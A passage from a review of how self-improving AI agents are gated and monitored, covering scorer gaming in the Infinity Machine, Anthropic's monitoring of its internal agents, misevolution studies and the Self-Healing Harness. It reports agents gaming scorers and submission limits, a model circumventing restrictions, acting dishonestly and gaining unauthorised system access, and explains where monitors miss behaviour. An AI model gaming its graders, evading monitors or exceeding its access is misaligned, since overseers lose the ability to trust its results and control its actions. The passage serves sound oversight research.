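Large gains can also be genuine, as when a version fixes a formatting mistake that had kept its score at zero. It therefore makes sense that the gate holds the change for a person to review instead of rejecting it outright.

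The threshold only catches crude cases. In another of the Infinity Machine's tasks, an invalid answer scored 0.813 and the best valid one scored 0.80. A rule that flags gains above 0.3 would miss that difference of 0.013. The gate also needs harder tasks before the threshold can matter. The current version already scored 0.927 on the seen tasks and 1.000 on the held-out ones. If scores on these tasks are capped at 1, as they are elsewhere in the system, no candidate could have gained more than 0.073, so the rule could not have been triggered.

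### Four gamed scorers

The agents gamed their scorers four times, usually within one round of attempts. Each time, they left the scorer unedited and found answers that its rules accepted but Ganesan had not meant to reward.

In the first case, the task was to build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. The agent got down to one parameter by turning four of the weights into fixed constants in the code, which the scorer didn't count. In the second case, the task was to find a quantum code of a certain size, and the scorer gave so much partial credit for near misses that a failed attempt at a larger code scored higher than a working smaller one.

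The other two cases came from a search for new planets in telescope data. The first version of the scorer accepted glitches as planets passing in front of their stars, and gave credit for pairs of stars that were easy to find and of little interest. Ganesan rewrote the scorer and put caps on some kinds of finding. An agent then worked out which kinds still had no cap, wrote this down as its plan, and submitted 240 supposed single events and 39 supposed pairs.

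Hidden data gave only partial protection. When Ganesan applied the stricter scorer to the first set of planet claims, their public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and their hidden score fell from 77.5 to 21.75. The hidden score had been inflated about as much as the public one because the same faulty rules produced both.

*Infinity Machine* attributes the honesty of its results to the hidden data and to careful testing of the scorers on known good and bad answers. In these four cases, the testing seems to have mattered more. For the neural network and the quantum code, the hidden score came from running the same public scorer a second time.

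Reading what the agents wrote also helped catch gaming. In two of the four cases, an agent had described the loophole in its own report or notebook before Ganesan found it in the scores. This check takes little effort, but it only works if agents write down what they are doing, and an agent working against its controls would presumably leave the loophole out.

Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, but also did not search the records systematically for one.

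### A score that pointed the wrong way

For the fourteen main problems, Ganesan wrote or checked the scorers. The system also has an autonomous mode, in which one agent chooses a problem and writes its scorer. In this mode, three checks replace human approval. First, the kernel runs the scorer on examples with known answers. A second agent then tries to build invalid solutions that the scorer will accept. After the search, a third agent, which has never seen the scorer, writes its own program to check the final result.

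One of these checks caught an error in the first autonomous run. The task was to find a large error-correcting code, and the agent that wrote the task gave the record as 215 codewords. The second agent found a public leaderboard that already listed a code with 223. Without this check, the system would probably have rediscovered a known code and reported it as new.

In the second run they all missed a basic mistake. The task involved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The best known network for 31 inputs uses 180 comparisons, and the aim was to find one with fewer. The scorer was supposed to give 186 comparisons a score of 0 and 175 a score of 1, but the agent that wrote it entered the two ends of the scale in the wrong order. As a result, a network with n comparisons scored (n − 175)/11 instead of (186 − n)/11.

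| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The kernel ran the scorer on eight example networks and got the right answer each time. The second agent built 23 invalid networks, and the scorer rejected them all. The third agent confirmed that the final network sorted every input with 180 comparisons. These checks tested whether a network was valid and how many comparisons it used, but not whether a better network got a higher score. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two documents gave different scores for the record, 0.545 and 0.4545, but did not work out why.

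The mistake did no damage, because the search never found a better network. One agent came close with a network of 179 comparisons that failed on a single input. If that network had worked, the search would have treated the new record as a worse result. The report would also have left it out, because it covers only the highest-scoring solution.

Ganesan made the same mistake by hand in the chip task and caught it before any agent ran. The remedy is to take two examples of known quality and check that the better one scores higher.

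Keeping a grader out of the agent's reach stops the agent from editing it but doesn't fix mistakes already in the grader. Those mistakes may even become harder to notice, since people are likely to trust a score more when they know the agent couldn't have tampered with it.

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, a long review of this kind of system, Weng (2026) thinks the evaluator and the permission controls should probably sit outside the loop that changes the agent. Weng also calls for held-out tests, audits of the agent's actions, and human review of the most important decisions. Held-out tests would not have caught the reversed score, since a scorer that ranks answers backwards does so on hidden data too, but a person reviewing the results might have caught it. Weng considers it an open question how much of this oversight people can automate, and the reversed score suggests that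 full automation is still risky.

### Who gets to see the hidden score

Ganesan took the idea of separate public and private scores from AIDE², where an agent's average private score decides whether a rewrite stays. No rewrite can change this rule, and every version gets the same budget for each task. A rewrite therefore can't win by using more resources, whereas the Infinity Machine lets a candidate use more and then checks how much it used.

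The private grade changed what the loop kept. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that had received a grade beat the current version on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score would have kept them. Some may have been real improvements that scored poorly on the private tasks by chance, because the private grade is also noisy. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a lucky grade can also let in a worse version, which every later rewrite then builds on.

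The agent doing the tasks never saw the private grade, but the agent that produced the rewrites could read the private grades of all earlier versions. Over 99 attempts, it could have learned what the private tasks reward. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run, and it beat the starting agent on all of them. The improvements seem to extend beyond the private tasks.

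*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes. The agents themselves could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which scored them against the hidden labels. The researchers also kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident.

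The agents still gamed the task. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem was often the right one, so they used it to label answers without the weaker model. They also repeated the same method with different random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best.

Suppose a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If an agent submits 100 independent runs and reports the best, the reported score will on average be about 0.05 above the method's true level, even if the method hasn't improved.

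Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions worked only at extreme limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. It is safer to keep a final set of data whose scores are never returned to the agents.

### Does a fixed grader hold the system back?

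A serious objection to barring the agent from editing its grader is that a system that can't improve its grader will eventually stop improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, points out that every self-improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgement, and argues that the loop can get no better than that signal.

This happened on a small scale in the chip task. Ganesan had set full marks at 289 femtojoules per operation, half the original design's figure. Both of the first agents beat that on their first attempt. Later agents could not raise their scores, and one handed back the design it had started from. Some researchers therefore want the grader to improve along with the agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the system did better on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, with an added AI code reviewer that evolved with the coding agents than it did with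 a fixed grader.

A person can still change a grader that the agent can't reach. Ganesan stopped the chip session, set full marks at 100 femtojoules and started again from the best design so far. The next session reduced the energy from 274.9 to 128.8 femtojoules. The agents never had access to the scale. Changing a grader this way takes human time, and Ganesan had to rewrite the scorer for the planet search four times.

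When a grader changes, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or a more lenient grader. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests keeping the evaluator that selects changes separate from the one that assesses safety, and using new graders to rescore saved versions of the agent. Suppose version 10 scored 0.70 under the old grader and version 20 scores 0.80 under the new one. If version 10 scores 0.78 under the new grader, then 0.08 of the apparent 0.10 gain came from the change of grader. The paper acknowledges that a fixed reference can miss new kinds of failure, and recommends adding new references while keeping the old ones for comparison.

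No grader can be perfect, whether it is fixed or evolving. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can always reach a verdict and accept exactly those changes that are improvements. To see why, suppose the current agent fails a certain task, and someone writes a new version that first works out what the grader will decide about it. The new version then fails the task if the grader will accept it and does the task correctly if the grader will reject it, so the grader is wrong either way.

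To exploit this, an agent would have to predict the gate's verdict, which is much harder if it can't see the gate's code or the test data. Under the theorem, the designer can still choose which mistakes to risk. A gate that rejects all doubtful changes will discard some good ones, as the Infinity Machine's gate may have done with the four lessons, but it will let fewer bad ones through.

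## Monitoring running agents for abnormal behaviour

A gate scores a self-modification on a handful of tests before it takes effect. The agent then works for days or weeks on tasks that were not in those tests, and a change that passed may still turn out badly. Behavioural monitoring gives the operator a second chance to catch a bad change by comparing the agent's behaviour on real tasks with its normal behaviour.

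### From actions to signals

A monitor needs a record made outside the agent, as agent 114 illustrated. The harness or the operating system can record each tool call with its inputs, each file the agent opens, each network address it contacts and the money it spends. The monitor turns these events into signals. For the billing agent, useful signals might be the number of customer records it opens per night, its spending per fix, or its first connection to an address that no earlier version had used.

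The model's written reasoning is also useful to monitor because it can show why an agent is about to delete a file, which a list of tool calls cannot. It is weaker evidence than the action itself, though, because it may not match what produces the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to monitor reasoning, actions and network activity together. They should also give the monitor the permitted scope of the exercise, because without it the monitor cannot tell which actions are not allowed.

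The simplest way to judge a signal is a fixed rule, such as "raise an alarm if the agent contacts an address that is not on this list". A rule is fast enough to block an action, and anyone can see why it raised an alarm, but it catches only what somebody thought of in advance. A statistical detector compares a number with its baseline. It would flag an agent that opened twice as many customer records as usual, even if nobody had predicted this, but it can't distinguish a good reason for the increase from a bad one. A second language model can read the transcript and judge whether an action fits the task. For example, it could flag an agent that deleted a whole folder when the user had asked it to delete one file. This method costs more and takes longer, and text the agent wrote can mislead the second model.

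Research prototypes often mix these methods. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns how an agent normally carries out a task and checks whether each new trace (the record of one run) follows the same structure. On its own benchmark, it beat five general-purpose language models used as judges. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis needs labelled templates for every scenario, and an agent that reorganises its own workflow would presumably need new ones. *TrajAD* (2026) instead trains a small language model to check traces. It prioritises catching anomalies over avoiding false alarms, which is reasonable on a benchmark but can be burdensome in use.

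### The cumulative sum

A self-modification lasts, so its effects recur. A small rise in the number of customer records opened looks like chance on any one night, but not if it continues for two weeks. The cumulative sum, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice a machine slipping out of adjustment, adds up these small differences:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the value on night t, m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S_t starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h.

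Suppose the billing agent normally opens 20 customer records a night, with a standard deviation of 4. The operator sets k = 2 (half a standard deviation) and h = 16 (four standard deviations), both common choices. After the third night, the agent changes one of its tools.

| Night | Records opened (x_t) | x_t − m − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
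| 4 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 9 | 25 | 3 | 18 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth night after the change. A rule that flagged any single night more than three standard deviations above average would have needed at least 33 records in one night, and would not have raised an alarm at any point. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative keeps a quiet month from hiding a later rise.

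Lowering the threshold h makes the detector respond faster but causes more false alarms. If the nightly counts are independent and normally distributed, an unchanged agent triggers this detector about once a year. Raising h to 20 reduces that to about once in two and a half years, but the detector then takes about ten nights instead of eight to catch a rise of one standard deviation. An operator monitoring thirty such independent signals at the lower threshold would get a false alarm about every eleven nights. Real workloads are less regular (billing work, for example, changes at month-end), so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

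The formula only detects increases. The operator needs a second sum, with the difference reversed, to detect decreases, such as the agent running 90 tests per fix instead of 400.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. A million actions then include 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

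99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Better detection barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all 100, only about 1% of the alarms would still be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Harmful actions can easily be that rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 safety documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists what the company's monitoring found. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. (Cases the monitoring missed are not in these figures.)

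Benchmark scores for detectors can therefore be misleading. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* reports an F1 score above 0.94 for TraceAegis. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies caught. If half the traces in a test are anomalous, a detector that reaches 94% on both measures flags 6% of the normal traces. If only one trace in 10,000 were anomalous, about one in 640 of that detector's alarms would be real. The same paper mentions an earlier classifier that did far worse, flagging 66.7% of benign data in a test on synthetic traces.

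### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it monitors its internal agents. Staff were already using the model widely, sometimes for tasks lasting hours or days. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads transcripts after the agent has acted. This review comes too late to prevent harm, so it is suited to harm that people can undo.

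There are two monitors. One receives only the agent's outputs, including its reasoning. The other also receives the inputs, so it can compare an action with what the user asked for. For most internal users, the coverage is as follows:

| Traffic | Monitor of outputs | Monitor of inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The most common harnesses | All outputs with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent takes an action |
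| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | None beyond the above | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also checks everything the first one flags. Sampling 25% of actions covers more than 25% of them, because each input contains the session so far, including earlier actions that weren't sampled. In a session with 20 actions, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it is about 4%.

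Each monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. An earlier version of the second monitor, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, flagged 0.3%. The newer version raised more alarms but also detected 100% of a set of artificial dangerous transcripts, up from 92%.

A second stage then discards 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarises the rest, so a researcher receives about 30 summaries a week. In all, people read around 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic gives no figure for the delay between an action and its review.

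To test the second stage, the researchers inserted five transcripts from a staged exercise into a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. Five is a very small sample, but applying these rates to the earlier example illustrates how a filter can help. If it removed 95% of the 9,999 false alarms and kept 80% of the 99 true ones, about 500 false and 79 true alarms would remain. About 14% of the alarms would then be real instead of 1%, but the filter would miss another 20 harmful actions.

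The system caught several of the model's most serious actions, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. The serious cases were mostly reckless ways of finishing a difficult task. The system also failed twice, when the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage forwarded neither, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for higher-risk behaviour.

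The monitor also misses more bad behaviour in long sessions. On a difficult benchmark, it caught 87% of the bad transcripts, but only 63% when researchers put 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless material before each one, and 32% when they also put another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers the last case less relevant to its own system, which checks a transcript many times as it grows.

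One result strongly supports monitoring agents that keep a memory. Anthropic trained a model to put faults into code only after it had worked several sessions with the same memory file. The company's safety audit missed the model, but runtime monitoring caught it. An audit of a fresh agent can easily miss behaviour that depends on what the agent has accumulated in memory.

The April system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward), which has its own monitoring. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off, so it did not meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. In July the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external evaluations, where a configuration mistake had left internet access open. It has since extended the offline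 monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For its own high-risk evaluations, it has also added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

People can also dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left the flawed environments in use for longer. One would expect this if reviewers are used to false alarms.

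OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with more stages. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow before people respond.

AI developers still largely test their monitors themselves. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and can be trusted. Trust is a concern because developers often build the monitors from their own models.

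### When normal behaviour changes

Anomaly detection assumes that normal behaviour stays roughly the same, but a self-improving agent changes its behaviour on purpose. If a bug-fixing agent learns to reproduce each bug before editing, it will run more tests and spend more per fix, and a detector still using last month's baseline will keep raising alarms. Refitting the baseline after every change can prevent these alarms, but it can also hide a large shift that happens in small steps.

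Suppose the agent changes itself once a week for twenty weeks, and each change adds two customer records a night, which is half a standard deviation.

| After change | Records per night | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.5 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 2 | 24 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 10 |

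For simplicity, assume that the agent opens exactly its current version's average number of customer records every night. If the operator refits m to each new version before monitoring resumes, x_t − m − k is −2 every night and the cumulative sum stays at zero. After twenty weeks, the agent opens three times as many records as it did at the start, without having triggered an alarm.

With m fixed at 20, the sum stays at zero in the first week and rises by 2 a night in the second, reaching 14. On the first night after the third change, it rises by 4 to 18, which sets off the alarm.

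The difference between two seven-night averages has a standard error of about 2.1 records, so a step of two records is about the size of the noise. More careful statistics on each step would not help much. The drift only becomes obvious when the operator compares versions several changes apart.

A rolling baseline, which covers only the last few weeks, has a weaker form of the same problem. It catches a sudden jump but misses a slow rise because the baseline rises with it. A fixed baseline catches both, but it also keeps flagging real improvements until people mute the alerts.

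The operator could instead require a reviewer to approve a new baseline after each change. The reviewer checks how behaviour has shifted, decides whether the change explains it, and signs off the new values. For the billing agent, more test runs would be easy to explain, while more customer records would need a reason. This takes people's time, and twenty reasonable approvals can still add up to ten standard deviations if the reviewer sees only the latest step, so the reviewer also needs to see the distance from the original version. A workable arrangement would be to use the latest approved baseline for nightly alarms and the original to limit total drift, with a full review required beyond, say, three standard deviations.

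Some signals probably shouldn't be measured against a moving baseline. For example, a rule that the agent may not contact outside addresses does not depend on what the agent did last week.

### Safety lost during self-improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changes as agents improve themselves. They looked for unintended harmful changes, which they call "misevolution", in weights, memory, tools and workflows. Some of the tests contained malicious requests or code, but no attacker was trying to corrupt the improvement process.

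Every tested model that updated its weights by writing its own coding problems and training on the solutions became less safe, even where the training data contained nothing overtly harmful. In a 200-step training run with safety tests every ten steps, the decline was gradual.

Memory made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, without any training. The agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious software and successfully complied with one (0.6%). With the saved strategies in its input, it refused 54.4% and successfully complied with 33 (20.6%).

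In another experiment, researchers gave seven models a memory of past cases and how each had been rated. The 40 test situations came from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. No model acted against the interests of users or the business without a memory, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases when they had one. For example, a medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot, because reassurance had been rated highly in the past. The researchers wrote these memories by hand to make a bad shortcut attractive, so the rate shows that models are susceptible but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

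They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds, with only ten questions per test. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A rolling baseline could catch a sudden change like this, but the slow decline in the weights experiment calls for a fixed baseline.

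In the tool experiments, agents made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of runs were unsafe, either because the tool was flawed or the agent used it carelessly. Agents also rarely spotted malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best model refused to turn such software into a tool in only 7.3% of cases.

For workflows, the researchers used AFlow, one of the systems in the tampering audit. After 20 iterations of optimisation for coding, the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most dangerous.

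Simple remedies helped, but not enough. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety benchmark from 59.5% to 62.75%. Asking agents to check outside software before using it worked best, raising the top model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

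These results show a gap in behavioural monitoring. The billing agent may never receive a request for malicious software in its normal work, so it could lose most of its willingness to refuse without any change in the monitored signals. To detect the loss, the operator would have to test the agent with the same set of harmful requests after every self-modification.

Shao and colleagues include such tests in a checklist for deploying self-evolving agents:

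| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Running code | Sandboxes with hard resource limits; security scans of every new or changed tool |
| Self-modification | A permanent record of all changes, with known safe versions marked; a tested rollback; safety tests before a change takes effect |
| Behaviour | Continuous monitoring against baselines; automated attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour; human review of any change to basic goals or safety limits |
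| Governance and data | Human approval for high-stakes actions; a written plan for shutdown, rollback and investigation; removal of unnecessary personal data |

They regard these measures as necessary but not sufficient, and did not test the checklist as a whole. The checklist also leaves the operator to decide which baseline to monitor against. The versions marked as safe would be a natural fixed reference, provided someone has checked how much each differs from the first version.

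## The Self-Healing Harness: letting a self-written change persist only on evidence

In their checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend testing a self-modification before it takes effect and monitoring afterwards. The Self-Healing Harness links the two. When a running agent's scores stall or drop, the Harness notifies the agent, which writes itself a rule to fix the problem. A program outside the agent then decides whether the rule stays. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this decision admission control.

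The agent can change only its written rules. Its weights and tools stay the same, and it cannot write to the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules. The Infinity Machine has a similar split between genome and kernel, but it tests every edit on the same few tasks, while the Harness builds its tests from the agent's own past sessions.

### Detecting a stall or a drop

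After every turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's task completion and coherence between 0 and 1. A low score early in a long task is normal, so the detector looks at how each score develops. It keeps the highest score so far, p, and the number of turns, z, since the score last rose at least 0.02 above the previous peak. There are two tests:

- Stall: z ≥ 10 and p < 0.5
- Regression: current score < p − 0.15

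If the billing agent's task completion climbs to 0.42 and stays there for ten turns, the detector reports a stall. Ten flat turns at 0.60 would not count as a stall, but a fall from 0.60 to 0.44 would count as a regression. An agent that starts at 0.10 and gains 0.02 every turn triggers neither test.

The detector takes its peak from the current session, so it needs no baseline of normal behaviour but can miss a decline between sessions. For example, an agent that used to reach 0.90 every night and now levels off at 0.55 triggers neither test.

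When a test is triggered, the service scores whether the agent chose the right tool in its latest turn and whether it gave that tool the right inputs. If either score is below 0.5, the Harness stores the session as a test case. If the operator has a direct check of the outcome, it can also confirm the failure. Without confirmation, the agent still gets a notice, but the session can't serve as evidence for a new rule.

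### From notice to rule

The Harness leaves the notice in a folder of files, and the agent sees only an index of that folder. The agent has to open the notice, look at the turn that went wrong and write a rule. One example in the paper is "verify the target path before any destructive action". The agent also has to open the files that hold its existing rules, so their full text stays out of its input until it needs them.

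The next turn waits for the scores, so a rule written after turn 12 can help at turn 13. If scoring takes longer than 18 minutes, the agent continues without the scores. The monitoring does not fail closed here, but the gate still won't make an untested rule permanent.

A new rule takes effect immediately but provisionally, and the gate then keeps or removes it. Tayebati and colleagues chose this design because a trial can't measure the effect of a rule that isn't in force. A bad rule can therefore do harm before the gate rejects it.

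### The admission test

The main test is a replay. The Harness runs stored sessions again with the new rule in force and compares the new scores with the old ones. It replays up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with scores that were good enough to be worth preserving. If Δ is the new score minus the old one, the gate accepts the rule when

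- Δ ≥ 0.05 for the target score in at least one failure case, and
- Δ > −0.05 for every score in every replayed case.

Suppose the billing agent keeps breaking other parts of the program when it fixes a bug. It proposes two rules at different times. Rule A is "before changing a function, find every place that uses it", and rule B is "run the full test suite after every edit". The numbers in this example are invented, and all other scores stay the same.

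| Replayed case | Score | Before | With rule A | With rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | Task completion (target) | 0.30 | 0.55 (+0.25) | 0.70 (+0.40) |
| Failure 2 | Task completion (target) | 0.40 | 0.42 (+0.02) | 0.60 (+0.20) |
| Protected case | Task completion | 0.90 | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.65 (−0.25) |
| Protected case | Correct tool | 0.85 | 0.88 (+0.03) | 0.84 (−0.01) |

The gate accepts rule A. The rule barely helped with the second failure, but one clear gain is enough, and the drop of 0.03 is within the margin. Rule B helped more with both failures, but the gate rejects it because the protected case got much worse. In that session, the agent spent so many turns running tests that it ran out before finishing the job.

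Some tasks can't be replayed, for example because the Harness would have to rebuild a whole computer environment each time. For these tasks, the gate uses a forward trial and keeps the rule if, over the next three sessions, the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. The trial includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere.

The gate is also easy to pass. Without earlier data, it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough for a rule to pass. If the failure really occurs in half of all sessions, a useless rule has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the gate kept all 70 rules the agents proposed.

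### Repairs that broke something else

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the Harness in 16 matched pairs, one for each combination of four models and four task sets. The task sets came from three benchmark families: AppWorld (168 tasks in everyday apps), Terminal-Bench (10 tasks) and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline (50 tasks) and a shop (114 tasks). The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted every task four times.

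The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Replay accepted 420 rules and led to the rejection of 383. Of those 383, 172 had not improved their target, and 211 (55%) had fixed it but made something worse that had worked before. So about a third of the rules that fixed their target in replay did damage elsewhere (211 of 631). A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept those 211 rules.

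The true share could be higher, since the gate checked at most two protected cases and did not pick the ones most relevant to the rule. It could also be lower, because each replay is a single run and an agent's scores vary by chance. A rule may have to pass 20 comparisons, with four scores for each of five replayed sessions. If each score had a 5% chance of dropping by 0.05 by luck alone, and the drops were independent, the gate would reject 64% of harmless rules (1 − 0.95²⁰).

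The choice of cases adds to this problem. Failure cases were chosen because they went badly, so on average they will probably go somewhat better the second time, even without a new rule. Scores on the protected cases will tend to fall, since those cases were chosen for doing well. Chance alone can therefore make a rule seem to fix its target and break something else. Some of the drops were too large to dismiss easily, including one of 0.60 in task completion. Replaying the same cases with no new rule would show how much of the 55% is noise, but the researchers did not measure how consistent the replays were.

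This noise is cause for concern. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested 100 skills (short written procedures that an agent saves for later use) on Terminal-Bench. When they compared two skills using one run of each, the better skill won 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. They also retested the results of 16 self-improvement runs. The systems' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but careful retesting put the real change between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

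Those tests scored each task as pass or fail, and the Harness's more detailed scores may be steadier. Zeng and colleagues found that some checks of intermediate steps were 13 to 57 times less noisy, though an agent that does better on such checks doesn't necessarily solve more tasks.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter gate that keeps a change only when it has beaten the current version often enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. At the default setting, that takes at least eight wins in a row, so a replay of five sessions could never be enough.

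### A small benefit at a considerable cost

Task scores were higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero. Terminal-Bench had ten tasks, too few to conclude much from. Elsewhere, the gains ranged from 0.004 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest result was for GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, whose score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (the confidence interval for the gain was 0.006 to 0.040). That agent fully solved about 9 of 166 tasks on the first attempt with the Harness, compared with 3 without it. It did not solve any task on all four attempts, with or without the Harness.

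For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score on a coding benchmark can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run is used. Tayebati and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over four attempts, and 16 gains out of 16 are unlikely to be pure luck. The gains are weaker evidence that the gate was responsible, because the agents with the Harness also received feedback during their work and often took more turns.

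The cost of running the tasks rose from $177 to $211, and the repairs cost another $93, bringing the total to 1.72 times the baseline. The study did not include a baseline agent that spent the same amount on something else, such as retrying each task.

The delay is a bigger obstacle for many uses. Tayebati and colleagues report that running time increased by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 7, although their per-attempt times imply a factor of 2 to almost 9. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an average attempt at a shop task went from 20 seconds to 175. Most of the extra time was spent waiting for the evaluator after each turn. Such a delay might be acceptable for an agent that fixes bugs overnight, but hardly for one talking to a customer. Anthropic's offline monitoring avoids this delay.

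The evaluator also made mistakes. During development, it penalised agents for using the Harness's tools to read their notices and rules. In a sample of its explanations, 14% blamed the agent for this, and the mistake produced 31 undeserved scores of zero. Clearer instructions reduced the share of such explanations to 0.17% and the number of undeserved zeros to one.

### Seventy approved rules

In one run, the agent got worse as its approved rules accumulated. The table covers two models on AppWorld and splits each run into quarters. Each figure is the model's average advantage over the same model without the Harness on the same tasks.

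| Model | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Active rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 | 13 to 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.031 | +0.001 | +0.040 | +0.018 | 10 to 47 |

By the end, Luna was doing slightly worse than it would have with no rules, although every rule had passed the gate. Its input per turn had also grown from 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline.

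The decline has a p-value of 0.02, but it was one of five trends the researchers examined. If none of the five were real, there would still be about a 10% chance of finding at least one this strong. Terra's advantage did not shrink in the same way, and both τ²-bench runs with such data improved as their rules accumulated. One run does not establish that 70 rules are too many.

Tayebati and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data can't separate. One is that the agent finds it harder to pick the right rule from a long list. Ye, Jiang and Guo (2026) tested this in *SkillBrowser* by giving models the same tasks with more and more skills to choose from. On one set of mathematics problems, a model opened the right skill 71.2% of the time when it saw 4 descriptions, but only 7.1% of the time when it saw 512. The effect may be small at 70 rules, though. In a test cited in the survey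 *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), models chose correctly 92% of the time among 64 skills and 78% among 128.

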